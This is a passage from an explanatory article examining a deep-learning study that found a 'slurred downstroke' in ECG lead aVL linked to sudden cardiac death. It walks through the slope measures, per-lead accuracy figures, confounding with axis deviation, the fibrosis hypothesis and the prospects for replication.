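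The other change was in lead aVL. In the low-risk beat, the line dropped steeply from the R peak into a sharp S wave. In the high-risk version, the line sloped down gently and the S wave was absent. Obermeyer and colleagues call this a "slurred downstroke" and know of no earlier description of it.

The method limits what the morphs can show about the published network. A separate network guided them. It had the same design but was trained on single beats instead of ten-second recordings, so it could not have used anything that varies from beat to beat. The morphs also stopped at the 90th percentile, while the high-risk group begins at about the 98th. The axis and the slurring changed together, so the network may have responded mostly to the axis.

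Researchers could separate the two by smoothing the end of the QRS complex in real low-risk ECGs without rotating the axis. As a control, they could smooth an equally long stretch elsewhere in the beat.

### Turning the slur into a formula

The autoencoder might have produced the slur itself by blurring the QRS complex. The team therefore needed to find the sign in real ECGs. They measured it with two simple quantities. If $v_t$ is the voltage in lead aVL at sample $t$, and there are $n$ steps from the R peak to the end of the QRS complex, then

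$$D_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |v_{t+1} - v_t|, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |v_{t+2} - 2v_{t+1} + v_t|.$$

The first difference, $D_1$, is the average steepness of the line. The second difference, $D_2$, measures how abruptly the steepness changes.

Suppose a sharp complex has voltages of 10, 6, 1, −4, −1 and 0, and a slurred one has 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. In the sharp one, the line moves by 4, 5, 5, 3 and 1, so $D_1$ is 18/5 = 3.6. In the slurred one, it moves by 2 each time, so $D_1$ is 2. $D_2$ is 11/5 = 2.2 for the sharp complex and 0 for the slurred one, because it is a straight line. Lower values of both therefore mean more slurring.

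In the Swedish data, patients with lower values were more likely to die suddenly, and blurring by the generator can't explain this. The measures also predicted arrhythmias in the United States, where the hospitals used another manufacturer's ECG system. In Taiwan, the association was about as large but not statistically significant.

A computer applies this definition the same way every time, which avoids disagreement between readers. However, the definition measures the heartbeat's height as well as slurring. If one heartbeat has the same shape as another but is half as tall, its $D_1$ and $D_2$ are half as large. The *Peer Review File* lists the variables the team controlled for, including the heart rate, the axis and the length of the QRS complex, but not the height of the R wave. Dividing both measures by that height would show whether the shape itself predicts death.

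### A visible sign in one lead and a signal in all of them

One referee was surprised that a change in a single lead was so strongly associated with the network's performance, and asked how well aVL and the other leads predict death on their own. In response, the team calculated $D_1$ and $D_2$ in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on one lead. All these figures come from the version the referees saw.

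| Lead | AUC of $D_1$ | AUC of $D_2$ | AUC of a network trained on this lead | Sudden deaths in that network's riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 3.4% |
| II | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 3.6% |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 3.8% |
| **aVL** | **0.58** | **0.58** | **0.79** | **3.0%** |
| aVF | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 3.3% |
| V1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.4% |
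| V2 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 3.4% |
| V3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| V4 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| V6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 3.7% |
| All twelve | – | – | 0.84 | 6.1% |

People noticed the slurring in aVL, where it was most conspicuous, but measures from most other leads predict death about as well, and those from lead III do slightly better. A network given only aVL is less accurate than most networks given a different single lead. Obermeyer's team wrote that the result "challenged our prior belief". Without the referee's question, readers would probably have concluded that the network relied on aVL.

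The table also shows that the named feature recovers only a small part of the network's accuracy. Its AUC of 0.58 is about a quarter of the way from guessing to the full network's 0.84. Among the 1.8% of ECGs with the most slurring in aVL, as measured by $D_1$, 1.4% preceded a sudden death, compared with 0.5% on average and 6.1% in the network's high-risk group. So a cardiologist who learned to spot the slur could not use it in place of the network.

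In their reply, the team described the two measures as a simple proxy for the shape in the morphs, which is itself only part of what the network uses. They said the features were meant to "generate physiological hypotheses", not to predict death. This defence is reasonable because a weak predictor can still lead to a mechanism. But they wrote in the published abstract that the biomarker "robustly predicts sudden cardiac death", and they did not give its AUC in the main text. "Robustly" is fair if it means that the association appears in two countries and remains after adjustment, but it will mislead readers who take it to mean "strongly".

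The team took the spread of the signal across leads as a hint that it comes from a diffuse process throughout the heart muscle. This does not follow, because every lead records the whole heart. Left anterior fascicular block is a fault in one small bundle of fibres, yet it changes the QRS complex in many leads. The limb leads are also redundant by construction. Lead aVL, for instance, is half the difference between leads I and III:

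$$\text{aVL} = \frac{\text{I} - \text{III}}{2}$$

Deleting aVL from the recording would therefore remove no information at all.

### Is it just left axis deviation?

The other referee pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL also occurs with left anterior fascicular block and axis deviation, and asked how much the new sign adds. The team fitted regressions of sudden death on $D_1$ or $D_2$ together with the axis and the other standard measurements.

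A one-standard-deviation fall in $D_1$ in aVL raised the yearly risk of sudden death by 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.08 points for a one-standard-deviation leftward shift of the axis. Both effects were significant. They are modest against an average risk of 0.52%, but $D_1$ does carry information that the axis lacks.

The evidence for $D_2$ is much weaker. In aVL, it was not significantly related to sudden death once the regression included the axis, although it was related to arrhythmias. Across the twelve leads, lower $D_2$ was associated with significantly more sudden deaths in three and significantly fewer in another three. The association with $D_1$ had the same direction in all twelve leads and was significant in nine. A team testing the sign in new patients should therefore choose $D_1$ beforehand as its main measure.

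Even for $D_1$, the regression assumes that risk changes linearly with the axis. If the relationship isn't linear, $D_1$'s association with risk could partly reflect the axis. Comparing patients whose axes are within a few degrees of one another would be a stricter test.

The paper also distinguishes the slur from other known signs. A delayed R peak has been linked to cardiac arrest, but it affects the start of the QRS complex and was no more common in the high-risk beats. Notches in the complex are another warning sign, but they should make $D_1$ and $D_2$ larger, not smaller.

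This part of the study did not use the lockbox. Obermeyer and colleagues say that all the morphing results come from the initial 60% of the data because each beat took hours to process and people then had to review the results. They consider this acceptable for work meant to generate hypotheses. But those reasons apply much less to $D_1$, which a computer can calculate for every ECG in the lockbox. For now, the best evidence that the feature predicts anything in patients not used to discover it comes from the American data, where the outcome was arrhythmia, not death.

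### The fibrosis hypothesis

To explain the slur, the team considered how the electrical wave crosses the heart. They imagined a uniform sheet of muscle cells with small obstacles scattered at random. Each obstacle splits the wave, so the longer it travels, the more directions it moves in. A lead lined up with the wave's original direction would record a normal start to the QRS complex and a weak, smeared end.

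The obstacles could be patches of fibrosis, a build-up of collagen between muscle cells, because collagen does not conduct electricity. Fibrosis could also explain the left axis deviation, because the bundle that fails in left anterior fascicular block is the thinnest and most easily damaged. Other researchers had already proposed that fibrosis causes sudden cardiac death.

A few patients had also had magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart with a contrast agent, which lingers in scarred tissue (fibrosis). Reviewers who did not know the patients' predicted risk found faint, diffuse traces of contrast significantly more often in the top 10% of predicted risk. The cardiologists who originally received these scans had not mentioned fibrosis in any of the high-risk patients' notes.

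This is the weakest part of the study, and Obermeyer and colleagues call it speculative. The scans compared patients by the network's score, not by the amount of slurring, so they link fibrosis to the score but provide little evidence about slurring. The network responds to many things, including the axis, and sicker patients may have more fibrosis whatever their QRS complex looks like. Doctors had also chosen who got a scan. A better test would compare patients with similar axes and heart disease, and check whether those with more slurring have more contrast in the muscle.

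Even that would not be conclusive, because MRI often misses diffuse fibrosis. Only a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of heart muscle, can confirm it. Nobody has yet compared biopsies with the new sign. If the hypothesis is right, patients with a slurred QRS complex should have more collagen between their muscle cells than patients with a sharp one.

Computer simulations of the heart could test the reasoning more cheaply, and the team suggests linking its generator to such models. Researchers could simulate one heart with scattered obstacles and another with a single large scar, then calculate $D_1$ for both. If both produced the same slurring, the sign could not distinguish diffuse fibrosis from the damage left by an old heart attack.

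### Outside views and the chance to replicate

In a commentary for *Nature*, Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, treats the study as proof that deep learning can lead to scientific discovery. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, quotes his conclusion that even the most studied data "could contain unread messages". Lai also refereed the paper, so his commentary is not a second, independent assessment.

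Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for cardiac arrest prevention in Los Angeles and worked on the 2024 ECG model, was more reserved. Chugh told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors could use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Patient Care Online (2026) likewise tells primary care doctors that the results are "not yet practice-changing". Both comments are about using the network in the clinic, not about whether the slur is real or what causes it.

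By late November 2026, five months after publication, no other group appeared to have published a replication or a detailed critique. According to HCPLive, Obermeyer's team has begun a second phase in which doctors will contact people with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. The patches could show whether these people have dangerous arrhythmias that nobody had recorded. HCPLive also lists the American and Taiwanese tests as part of the second phase, but the team had already finished them.

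Outside groups cannot easily check the network itself. The code and the Taiwanese ECGs are public, but without the network's weights, the parameters set by training, nobody else can edit a heartbeat and see how the published network's score changes. During the review, a referee objected that the team had not released the weights. The team replied that it wanted to release them but was unsure how European privacy law would apply to a network trained on patients' data, and hoped to reconsider after publication.

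Researchers can test the named feature without the model's weights because, as the team pointed out to the referee, anyone with digital ECGs can calculate the two differences. A hospital with its own ECGs and death records could specify the lead, the formula and the expected direction of the effect in advance, then test within weeks whether patients with a low $D_1$ die suddenly more often than others with the same axis and LVEF.
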